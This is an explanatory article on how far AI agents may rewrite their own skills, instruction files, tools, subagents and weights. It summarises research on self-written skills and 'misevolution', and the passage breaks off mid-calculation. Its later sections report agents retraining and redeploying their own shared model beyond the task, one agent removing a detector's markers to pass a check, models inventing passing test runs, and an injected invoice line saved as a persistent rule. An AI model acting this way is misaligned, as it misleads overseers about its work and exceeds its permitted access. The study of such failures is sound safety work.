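# Limits on the instructions, skills, tools and subagents an AI agent may create for itself

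## What can an AI agent change about itself?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads text, requests an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and repeats these steps until the job is finished. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula Agent = Model + Harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration outside the model. One well-known harness is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, Claude Code supplies its model, Claude, with file access, a command line, permission checks, memory loading, and the loop itself.

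People use the word "harness" loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that some writing uses it for a whole product and other writing only for the layer that coordinates calls to the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* applies it to the runtime layer around the model, including settings. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by what it controls, which includes what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it keeps its state and when it has to stop. This last definition is more useful for thinking about limits.

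A model carries nothing from one session to the next by itself. Each session starts with an empty context window, the text that the model can draw on at one time, so what an agent learns lasts only if it is saved somewhere the harness reads again. Those places make up the agent's configuration: its instruction file, memory, skills, tools, subagents and permission settings. Most of them are ordinary files, so an agent that can edit files can edit them unless something stops it.

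Suppose a software company sells a bookkeeping agent to many small firms. One customer, a bakery, uploads a bank statement, and the totals don't reconcile. After some trial and error, the agent finds that the bank's export file swaps the money-in and money-out columns. It corrects the import and saves a skill so that it won't have to solve the problem again next month. Every other customer with that bank could use the same skill. But the agent found the quirk while reading the bakery's statement, which shows what the bakery pays its flour supplier and landlord, whose names are private to the bakery.

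### The parts of a configuration

The table shows how Claude Code handled each part in late 2026, with the model's weights added for comparison.

| Part | Form | When it loads | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Text file of standing orders | At the start of every session | Until someone edits it |
| Memory | An index file plus one note per topic | The top of the index at the start, the notes on demand | Until a person or the agent deletes it |
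| Skill | Folder with a SKILL.md file and optional scripts | Name and description at the start, the rest when a task calls for it | The file until deletion, its loaded text until the session ends |
| Tool | Built-in function, or an outside service listed in a settings file | For outside services, names at the start and full definitions on demand | As long as the entry stays in place |
| Subagent | Text file with a description, a prompt and often a list of tools | Description at the start, prompt when the subagent runs | The file until deletion, a running subagent within one session |
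| Permission settings | Rules in a settings file | The harness checks them at each tool call | Saved rules until removal, some approvals only for the session |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces | With the model | Until further training |

Instruction files and memory differ mainly in who usually writes them. The user usually writes the instruction file (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, AGENTS.md in many other products), but can ask the agent to add a line. The agent writes its own memory and decides what is worth keeping. Anthropic sorts these notes into four kinds: facts about the user, corrections, ongoing work, and pointers to information elsewhere. In the bookkeeping case, "this client's financial year ends in March" is a memory, and "never post an entry to a closed period" belongs in the instruction file. The fix for the bank's file is a procedure, so it belongs in a skill.

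Claude reads both kinds of file as context and tries to follow them, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will. If two instructions conflict, the model may follow either. An agent might therefore still write new skills even if an instruction file forbids it.

Permission settings work differently, because the harness enforces them whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic describes three types of rule, which deny an action, ask a person about it, or allow it. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a permanent rule in the agent's configuration, which covers later sessions in the same code repository. An approval to modify files lasts only until the session ends.

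The usual guide for such rules is least privilege, an old principle of computer security that each program should have only the permissions its job needs. The bookkeeping agent needs to read statements and post entries to a ledger, but it doesn't need to send payments or edit its own permission file. If the harness withholds those last two permissions, a mistaken note or bad skill can't lead the agent to use them.

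An agent needs tools to do anything other than answer with text. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside services such as databases and messaging systems. A new entry in a settings file can give the agent a set of new actions. An agent with a command line can also write and run a script, which is effectively a new tool.

A subagent has its own context window, prompt and permissions. It works on one task and returns a summary. The agent can write the file that defines a subagent, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code usually picks up a new or edited file within a few seconds, in time for the next task the agent delegates.

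An agent changes its model's weights by training on data it has produced itself, and an agent that rents its model from a provider normally has no access to them. The weights matter here mostly as a contrast with configuration. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) stress in their security survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, that nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights, whereas a person can undo an edit to a text file by restoring the old text. That is an advantage of configuration changes, provided that someone notices the bad edit and has kept the earlier version.

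### What a skill file contains

Claude Code, Hermes (an open-source agent from Nous Research) and other harnesses share one format for skills. Anthropic introduced the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that must give a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by free text. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

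The bookkeeping agent's skill could look like this, for an invented bank:

```
---
name: examplebank-import
description: Corrects the swapped money-in and money-out columns in
  Example Bank export files. Use when importing an Example Bank statement.
---

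## When to Use
The statement is an export file from Example Bank.

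## Procedure
1. Swap the "Money in" and "Money out" columns.
2. Import the rows into the ledger.

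## Pitfalls
PDF statements from the same bank have the columns in the right order.

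## Verification
Opening balance plus money in, minus money out, equals closing balance.
```

The four headings come from the template in Nous Research's *Skills System*, the part of the Hermes manual on skills. The standard itself leaves the layout of the body to the writer.

A harness loads a skill file in stages to save room in the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). At startup it loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens per skill. It loads the body, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens, when the agent decides that a task calls for the skill. It loads scripts and reference files only when the agent needs them. An agent with 200 skills therefore starts with about 20,000 tokens of names and descriptions, instead of the million tokens needed to load every body at the recommended maximum.

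Anthropic illustrates this sequence with a skill for PDF files. The context window starts with the harness's standing prompt, the descriptions of all the skills and the user's request. Claude judges the PDF skill relevant and opens its SKILL.md. That file points to a second file on filling in forms, so Claude opens that too before starting the task. The skill also includes a script that extracts a form's fields, which Claude can run without reading the script or the PDF into the context window.

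The description matters a great deal because it is all the model sees when it chooses a skill. The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. If an agent saves a sound procedure under a vague description, it may never use that procedure. A description that is too broad leads the agent to use the skill in tasks where it does harm, such as swapping a bank's columns when they were already right.

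Deleting a bad skill also does not stop its text from influencing sessions that have already loaded it. Claude Code puts the body of a skill into the conversation as a single message and, as Anthropic explains, does not read the file again on later turns.

Skills overlap with the other parts of the configuration, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish them in *SoK*, a survey of skills in agents. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, a plan lasts for one task, a memory records what happened, and a skill records how to do something. By their definition, a skill needs a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a test for when it is finished, and a name the agent can use to call it. The invented file above has all of these, though only in plain English.

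Agents were saving their own skills before Anthropic introduced its skill file format in 2025. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, set itself increasingly hard tasks. When it succeeded at a new one, as Jiang and colleagues describe, the solution became a candidate for its library of skills, which it stored as program code. When Anthropic introduced its format, it still only hoped to let agents write and edit their own skills later. This is now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents a command, /verify, that builds and runs a user's program to check a change. If no steps for doing so are recorded, it writes the ones that worked into a SKILL.md file for later runs and other agents to follow. Hermes goes further by prompting its agent to save a skill whenever it has worked out a procedure worth repeating. In practice, this includes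 when it gets past a dead end or the user corrects it.

### The formal state and the update rule

Lin and colleagues give a compact notation for all this. They write the state of an agent at step $t$ as

$$\theta_t = (M_t, C_t, T_t, W_t)$$

$M_t$ is the model's weights. $C_t$ stands for what they call cognitive resources, meaning all the text that shapes the model's reasoning through the context window: prompts, memory, worked examples and written procedures. $T_t$ is the set of tools and executable skills. $W_t$ is the architecture, which includes the program that decides which component runs when, and also the permission rules and the walls of the sandbox (the closed-off environment in which the agent's commands run). One step of change is then

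$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the trajectory, a record of what the agent observed and did and what came of it, $r_t$ is the feedback, and $f$ is whatever procedure turns these into a new state. Feedback can be a numerical score, a written criticism or just an outcome in the world.

In the bookkeeping case, $\tau_t$ contains the bakery's statement, the failed import and the corrected one, and $r_t$ is the fact that the balances now agree. The new state has one more text file in $C$, and $M$, $T$ and $W$ are unchanged. If the agent had also written a script to swap the columns, $T$ would have grown too, because Lin and colleagues sort by form, putting text that the model reads in $C$ and code that runs in $T$. A single skill folder can contain both. A subagent probably also spans two categories, because its prompt is text but its place in the workflow is architecture.

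Parts of the rule $f$ can lie inside $\theta$, which matters for setting limits. For example, if an instruction file contains the line "save a skill after every difficult task" and the agent can edit that file, the agent can rewrite the rule that governs its own changes. The problem is more serious with permission rules, because an agent that can change $W$ could remove the check meant to restrain it.

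The other feature is that $\tau_t$ includes everything the agent has read. In the bakery's case, that means the supplier names as well as the quirk, and only $f$ determines what reaches the saved file. It can also include text from an attacker. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. A dishonest supplier might add a line to an invoice telling any automated reader to save a new rule for paying supplier bills into a different account. This can work because instructions and data both reach the model as text in one context window. The damage ends with the session if the agent cannot change itself. But Lin and colleagues argue that when an agent can, the same line may be saved in memory or a new tool and keep working after the attacker has left. Their experiments on Hermes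 support this.

The survey's formal definition of a self-evolving agent is narrower than the everyday sense of an agent that changes itself. It requires that feedback steer the changes, that the changes last across sessions, and that the agent decide when and what to change without a person's approval at each step. An agent whose owner approves every new skill is therefore outside the class that the survey found so hard to defend, but it also loses some of the autonomy that makes it useful.

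### Creating, saving and activating a change

Lin and colleagues divide each round of change into stages, after an initial set-up called Bootstrap. In Propose, the agent drafts one or more changes. In Evaluate, it scores the drafts and keeps the best. Commit writes these into the agent's state. In Serve, the agent does its ordinary work in the new state, which produces the trajectory for the next round. Some systems skip a stage.

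For placing limits, it is more practical to divide the process slightly differently, into creating a change, saving it and activating it. Creation covers Propose and Evaluate, and saving is Commit. Activation is when a saved change begins to affect what the agent does. Lin and colleagues have no separate stage for activation, but the gap between saving and activation can be long, and several products make use of it. By default, Hermes lets the agent write skills freely. If the owner turns on an approval setting, the harness holds every skill write in a pending folder until a person accepts or rejects it. Pending writes survive a restart. Hermes also ignores skills that come with a downloaded code repository until the user marks that repository as trusted.

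Claude Code monitors its existing skill folders for changes, and Anthropic states that a new or edited skill takes effect in the current session. A safety check that ran only at startup would miss these changes.

A limit can apply at any of these points. A harness can withhold the tool that writes skills, make the folder read-only, or refuse to load a file that nobody has approved. Withholding the tool is the simplest option, but it prevents the agent from recording any lessons it might have learned. Requiring approval before loading a file preserves the draft, but somebody has to read it.

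Where a skill is saved also determines who gets it. According to Anthropic, a skill in a Claude Code user's personal folder loads in all of that user's projects on the machine, one in a project folder loads for everyone who works in that repository, and one in an organisation's managed folder loads for every user on the machines that receive it. The bookkeeping company faces the same choice with higher stakes. The new skill helps only the bakery if it is saved in the bakery's folder. Saving it in a folder that every customer's agent reads would help every firm that uses the bank, but anything else in the file would reach those firms too.

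The invented skill above would be safe to share, but the agent could just as easily have illustrated the pitfall with a real row from the statement, including the flour supplier's name. Nous Research asks for "lessons, not logs" in Hermes's skills, meaning a general rule with a brief reason, and no dates, quoted chat or story of the incident. It wrote that rule to keep skills useful, but following it would also help protect privacy. Nous lists three automatic checks for this purpose, which look for text crowded with issue numbers, too many reference files and an overlong body. The checks only warn, and none of them would detect a supplier's name.

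## Do agents work better when they write their own skills and instructions?

The strictest limit would stop an agent from saving anything. The bookkeeping agent would then have to work out the bank's swapped columns again every month, unless a person wrote the skill for it. How much this limit would hurt depends on how good agents' own skills are, and the experiments seem to contradict each other. In some, agents do worse with their own skills than with none, while in others their skills work better than skills written by human experts.

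Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that human-written skills raise agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while self-written ones lower it by 1.3. Those figures come from an early version of SkillsBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for skills. The current paper, *SkillsBench* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), has replaced them with figures that are much worse for self-written skills.

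### Skills written before the work starts

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work, and a program checks each result. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without human-written skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% without materially increasing running time. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

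For three of the combinations, they also tested self-written skills. One session of the agent was given the task and Anthropic's official skill for writing skills, and was told to write skills for the task without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only the new skills. All three combinations scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

Bad advice explains only part of this fall. Li and colleagues examined a few runs chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's), the agent never opened the skills. An unread skill shouldn't make an agent do worse than no skill, so part of the fall remains unexplained. Where agents did read their skills, some contained mistakes stated as fact. One skill gave a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and the agent's answer for the object's mass was off by a factor of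 a thousand. That example is debatable, because the benchmark's checker now also accepts the millimetre reading.

A more basic problem is that the agent wrote these skills before it had done the work. It had no experience to record, only what the model already knew and what it could see in the task's files. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the agent uses each skill immediately on the task it was written for, so the experiment doesn't test reuse on other tasks. The bookkeeping agent, by contrast, saves its fix after the balances agree.

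The benchmark also favours human-written skills. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they took skills from the top quarter of their quality scale. The average gain they report is therefore for good skills on tasks where skills make a difference.

Still, other work gives little reason to expect untested skills to help much. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports that model-written skills did not significantly improve performance over the task prompt alone across 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations. Here too, the agents could not run a skill and revise it.

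### Skills and instructions revised after feedback

The best result for self-written skills comes from the same benchmark. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, describe a system that repeatedly tests and revises a skill:

1. One session of the model writes the skill and runs it.
2. A separate session, which cannot see the skill, writes tests based on the task's instructions, inputs and output. It reports any failures to the first session, which revises the skill.
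3. Once the output passes, the system runs the benchmark's hidden tests and reveals only whether the skill passed or failed.
4. After a failure, the second session writes harder tests and the cycle repeats, with at most five rounds of hidden tests.

The table compares the pass rates from both papers. "Untested" means that the agent wrote the skills in one pass.

| Experiment | Model | No skill | Human-written | Self-written, untested | Self-written, tested and revised |
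|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 87 tasks, 3 runs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% | – |
| Same | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% | – |
| Same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues (CoEvoSkills), 85 tasks, 5 runs | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 53.5% | 32.0% | 71.1% |

CoEvoSkills, in the last column, had an advantage over the others. It used the hidden tests' results on the same tasks that Zhang and colleagues later scored, and it kept the best version it found. The human-written skills had no such feedback. The result therefore shows that an agent can become much better at a task that it will repeat and whose outcome it can check, but not that the skill would help with a new task.

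The same skills raised the pass rates of six other models by 35 to 44 points, but again on the same tasks. On those tasks, a skill that recorded the details of one solution would help other models as much as a general method would. Li and colleagues found such a case among their own runs, where the clearest success for a self-written skill came from an answer key that listed every page element the checker would inspect.

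Testing also takes work. CoEvoSkills needed an average of 4.1 rounds of checking and 2.4 rounds of hidden tests per task. For a company, that work would be worthwhile only if similar tasks came up again often enough.

Agents can revise their instruction text in a similar way. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, has the model repeatedly make attempts, reflect on them and curate the lessons in its context. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the agent improve this procedure. It reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks, with training 13.6 times faster and 4.8 times fewer trial runs. However, accuracy on the training tasks can be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

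In *EvoAgent*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) report a gain of about 28% for a foreign trade assistant that can propose skills from its past sessions. This is weak evidence for self-written skills. On 172 test cases, they compared the whole assistant with a bare call to GPT-5.2, which received only the final question, without the stored history. They ran the comparison once, and GPT-5.2 judged its own answers. When they put GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 into the same harness, the scores fell by about 13% and 15%. They acknowledge these problems. They also did not measure whether the assistant improves as it accumulates skills. In the open-source release, a user must confirm each skill, but nothing tests it on tasks first.

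### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, used six methods to write skills from one set of tasks, froze the skills, and scored them on other tasks of the same kind. They tested one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on six benchmarks, which included spreadsheet edits, software bugs and clinicians' health questions.

They measured each skill's gain against the same agent without a skill. If $a_q(s)$ is the success rate with skill $s$ on task set $q$, and $a_q(\varnothing)$ is the rate without one, then

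$$G_q(s) = 100\,[a_q(s) - a_q(\varnothing)], \qquad \text{Retention}(s) = G_{\text{test}}(s) - G_{\text{train}}(s)$$

The comparison with no skill matters because the test tasks may be harder than the training tasks. On the spreadsheet benchmark, the agent without a skill scored 15 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks. With the worst-affected skill, the drop was 30 points, so that skill's retention was −15.

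Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, thirteen kept part of it, and three kept none. Ten of the 36 led to lower scores on the test tasks than using no skill. Some of these losses may be noise, since the test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks and a single task could move a score by up to 5.9 points.

The skills that transferred badly were often fixes for one task written as rules for every task. In one run, the instruction to create a summary file "when required" became an instruction to always create one. That edit raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. The bookkeeping agent would make the same mistake if it concluded that every bank swaps its columns.

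Piao and colleagues also tested their own method, which saves only a general guide to writing skills. The agent uses the guide to write a new skill for each task, then discards the skill. This method had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, beating the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. Unlike the other methods, it could also check its output and retry once, so it's unclear from the experiment how much of the gain came from the new skills. The design would be easier to limit because only the guide lasts from one task to the next.

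### Rewriting without feedback

Agents also rewrite existing skills to shorten them or fix apparent mistakes, often without any feedback on whether the new version works. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to improve expert-written skills thirty times in a row without running a task. Each model then used its own final version. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, and from 40.2% to 25.7% after all thirty. On a set of medical calculations, the models did slightly worse with the final skills (78.7%) than with no skills (81.1%).

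To see what had disappeared, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. They checked which of the expert's points appeared in these ten. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the points that appeared in all ten had survived, compared with 23.1% of those in none. On SkillsBench, restoring the lost points that only the expert had supplied raised the pass rate by 8.8 percentage points, twice as much as restoring the other lost material.

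In the bookkeeping skill, the line about the swapped columns is the kind of content most at risk of deletion. A model asked to describe how to import a bank statement would be unlikely to mention it, so an agent that tidies its own library may delete the one line that made the skill worth saving. This is a practical concern for Hermes, which by default edits skills without a test, as Guo and colleagues note.

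*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) attributes 65.7% of the cases it classified to skills steadying the agent's procedure, and only 4.5% to their supplying explicit knowledge. This seems to be a different explanation of why skills help, but the expert's points in Guo and colleagues' experiment included steps as well as facts. A model may know each step and still not choose the expert's procedure unless it is told to.

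### Do stronger models change the picture?

The models in the table above are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer results cover only parts of the comparison.

*ScienceCUA* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on tasks in six scientific programs. A library of skills and reference notes that the system had revised through use raised the success rate from 75.19% to 77.30%. The gain is small, perhaps because the model already solved most of the tasks. The test did not compare these skills with human-written ones.

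A stronger model may still write better skills for a weaker one. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote skills for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a benchmark of 175 tasks, the skill it wrote with a method called Trace2Skill scored 5.4 points above the human-written starting skill, which Qwen's own version had failed to beat. The skill it wrote with another method, SkillOpt, scored 2.7 points below the human-written one. The Trace2Skill version had passed a validation test, but the researchers had not revalidated the SkillOpt version. Two skills are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that skills need testing even when a stronger model writes them.

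Blind rewriting seems to do damage with newer models too. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026. After thirty rewrites on SkillsBench, it had kept only 7% of the points that were missing from all ten of the skills it wrote itself.

### When is a self-written skill worth keeping?

An agent has the strongest case for writing its own skill when it has learned something from the work that it couldn't have written down beforehand, can check the outcome, and will face similar tasks again. The bank's swapped columns meet all three conditions. The closing balance gives a reliable check, and another statement will arrive next month. Before saving the skill, the harness could replay it on an older statement from the same bank and on one from a different bank. The second replay would catch a description so broad that the skill would run where it does harm.

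Human-written skills are better when an expert already knows the procedure and the agent can't reliably check its own. For example, the bookkeeping agent's balances would agree even if it treated an unusual expense incorrectly for tax. An accountant's instructions would be more useful than the agent's guess, and the agent shouldn't rewrite them without feedback.

But someone has to write the right skill and give it to the agent. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) finds that human-written skills help less when an agent must pick them out from distracting ones or find them in a collection of 34,000. When the collection lacks the skills written for the task, results approach those with no skills. An agent that saves every skill it writes could have the same selection problem in its own library.

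A ban on saving untested skills would therefore probably do little harm to results and might improve them. A ban on all self-written skills would give up some real gains, although their size on new tasks is uncertain and no experiment here compares all the options using the strongest current models. A company could recover part of the loss by having the agent report what it found and a person write the skill. This would take a few minutes for the swapped columns, but the work would grow with every additional bank or customer.

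## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking the agent?

A bad skill usually just makes an agent worse at its job, but other changes improve its performance while causing harm elsewhere, even when nobody asked for them. One recent case involved the model's weights, which most agents can't access.

### An agent that retrained its own model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a system that the AI security company Irregular built around an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same saved weights, so replacing those weights would change both the application and every later session of the coding agent.

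The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. A request to add a column containing the rating minus 1.09, for example, should produce this:

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

The application began with a score of 0% on a set of held-out kelp queries, which made any improvement easy to measure.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, training software, the weights, and the means to deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it (trained it further on data the agent had chosen), and replaced the old model with the new one.

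Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when Irregular provided a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. Irregular describes carrying out the whole update as "less reliable" but gives no rate in its summary, so the experiment is better evidence that such an update can happen than of how often it would.

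Irregular also reported that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information during training and reproduce it later without access to the original source. Self-modification also removed a refusal that the model had learned. These changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

Suppose the bookkeeping company hosted its own model in this way. A coding agent might respond to complaints about the swapped columns by fine-tuning the model on real bank statements. Imports would then work, but the name of the bakery's flour supplier might appear in another customer's session. Deleting a skill file would not remove the name from the model.

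The agent's choice was fairly ordinary engineering. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a coding agent both produces code and is partly made of it. Irregular's agent changed itself during a repair, and its instructions did not specify whether the model was off limits.

### Safety before and after self-improvement

Harm can also come from changes outside the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps it follows). They call such harm "misevolution". In several experiments, they tested an agent's safety, let it improve itself on ordinary tasks, and tested it again.

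The table gives the main before-and-after results. The malware tests use 160 requests for malicious code. An agent can fail at a request without refusing it, so the two rates may not add up to 100%.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with an added caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: strategies from software repairs | Refused to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Same | Wrote the malware | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
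| Workflow: steps for coding tasks | Refused to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Same | Wrote the malware | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory: records of past customers | Harmed the user or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The fall in the first row is surprising because the agent's experience was ordinary. It worked on software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its context window, it refused only about half of the requests for malware, although its weights had not changed. The baseline was an agent with no memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the fall or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

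Self-training also reduced safety. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model writes and solves its own coding problems, and is rewarded for useful problems and correct solutions. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way, and all gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests than before the training. This happened even when the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. More safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

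The pattern also appeared in an agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after training it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the sites. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and that further learning easily undoes it. This could also explain the lost refusal in Irregular's experiment, but neither experiment tests it directly.

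### Lessons that go too far

The last row of the table comes from a different kind of test. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. None of the models responded unsafely without the record, but when they had it, leading models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent had a record of success with reassurance and breathing exercises, and it offered only those to a user with a gunshot wound.

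Because the researchers wrote these records by hand, the 71.8% figure is weak evidence of how often a working agent would collect such a misleading history. A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service suggests that it can happen. The agent behaved safely at first. Shortly before round 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety fell sharply from about round 60.

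The same mistake occurred in experiments by Piao and colleagues, where a rule changed "when required" to "always", which lowered the benchmark score by a few points. An agent that can issue refunds would give away its employer's money if it made this mistake, and its ratings might improve as it did so.

An agent can also apply a tool too broadly. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data by looking for a fixed list of items, such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used it on medical data, where the tool missed ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient. The bookkeeping company could have the same problem if its agents wrote their own filter for removing private data from skills. A filter that worked for the bakery might miss something that identifies a law firm's client.

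To measure this kind of failure, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive. The second might involve an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, sometimes because the tool was faulty and sometimes because they skipped a necessary check when using a sound tool. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. Failures were common in these tasks, but the study had no baseline without tool reuse, so it doesn't show how many of them reuse caused.

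Telling an agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules helped, as the table shows, but much of the harm remained. More capable models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Of the seven models in the memory test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible, despite being one of the most capable, and GPT-5 was the least susceptible. All seven are now well behind the best models.

### Success measures that leave something out

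The workflow result in the table came from AFlow, a program that was searching for better coding performance. It started with a single step that wrote an answer, tried variations for 20 rounds, and settled on three independent attempts followed by a step that chose among them. This workflow looks harmless and is probably good for most coding. But when the request was for malware, the choosing step could pick a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a pretend message, because more complete code was better by the standard the search had used.

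An older system shows both how much this sort of search can gain and how it can go wrong. In theory, a Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system repeats these steps:

1. It picks a coding agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
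2. The system analyses the agent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The weights stayed fixed. After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Some of the gain carried over to new tests. An agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

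One of the improvements was to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, much as AFlow had done. The coding score did not measure whether this made the agent more likely to write malware. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents they generated, which they ran in sandboxes. They warned that improving an agent against a benchmark that leaves out safety could make it less safe over successive versions.

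The tampering came in a separate experiment. When the context grew long, the model sometimes made up a test run, including a report that all the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix, scoring each new agent by whether a detector found invented tool use in its logs. Some agents made real progress, but one scored well by removing the markers the detector relied on, which hid the problem without solving it.

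Lin and colleagues argue more generally that any safety mechanism an agent can redesign becomes something else for it to optimise. The Darwin Gödel Machine was only partly protected against this. Its agents could not change the archive or how the system selected from it, but they could change the code that produced the logs used for scoring, so protecting the scoring program alone was not enough.

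Similar systems have since extended what an agent can change. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), published at about the same time, reported that its agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench problems. In Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent rewrites another's instructions and can also rewrite its own. *SIA-W* improves the harness and then trains the model's weights. Training the weights added 16 percentage points on a legal benchmark compared with improving the harness alone.

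The measures still have gaps. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that some coding tasks in Hyperagents gave the agent a repository without the hidden tests or reference solution, but left in the repository's history, where an agent might find them. The developers of Hyperagents confirmed the flaw and the proposed fix, which was to delete the history. The older models in the original experiments may never have exploited the flaw. But a self-improving agent that did would earn a higher score, and the system would probably keep the change that led the agent to exploit it.

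Models can also write unwanted instructions for themselves without changing any code. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks, as Popular AI reports in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026).

A measure can omit ease of maintenance as well as safety. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that updated a program called CronTab for a newer version of Python. The update passed the tests but left some names in the code undefined. When the agent later had to add a small feature for weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed because of the earlier work. The same agent completed the later task when it started from the human developers' version. A skill or tool can likewise pass every test when the agent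 saves it and still cause problems later.

### Safety steps that cost time

A safety check often slows every task a little and helps with very few. Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks the owner to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details. In most months the changes are genuine, so a revised skill that skips the question finishes sooner and produces the same correct balances. If the company keeps whichever version is fastest, it will probably keep the one without the check.

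A short calculation shows how easily a test could miss the difference. If the danger arises in a fraction $p$ of tasks, and each new version faces $n$ independent test tasks, the chance that the danger appears at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

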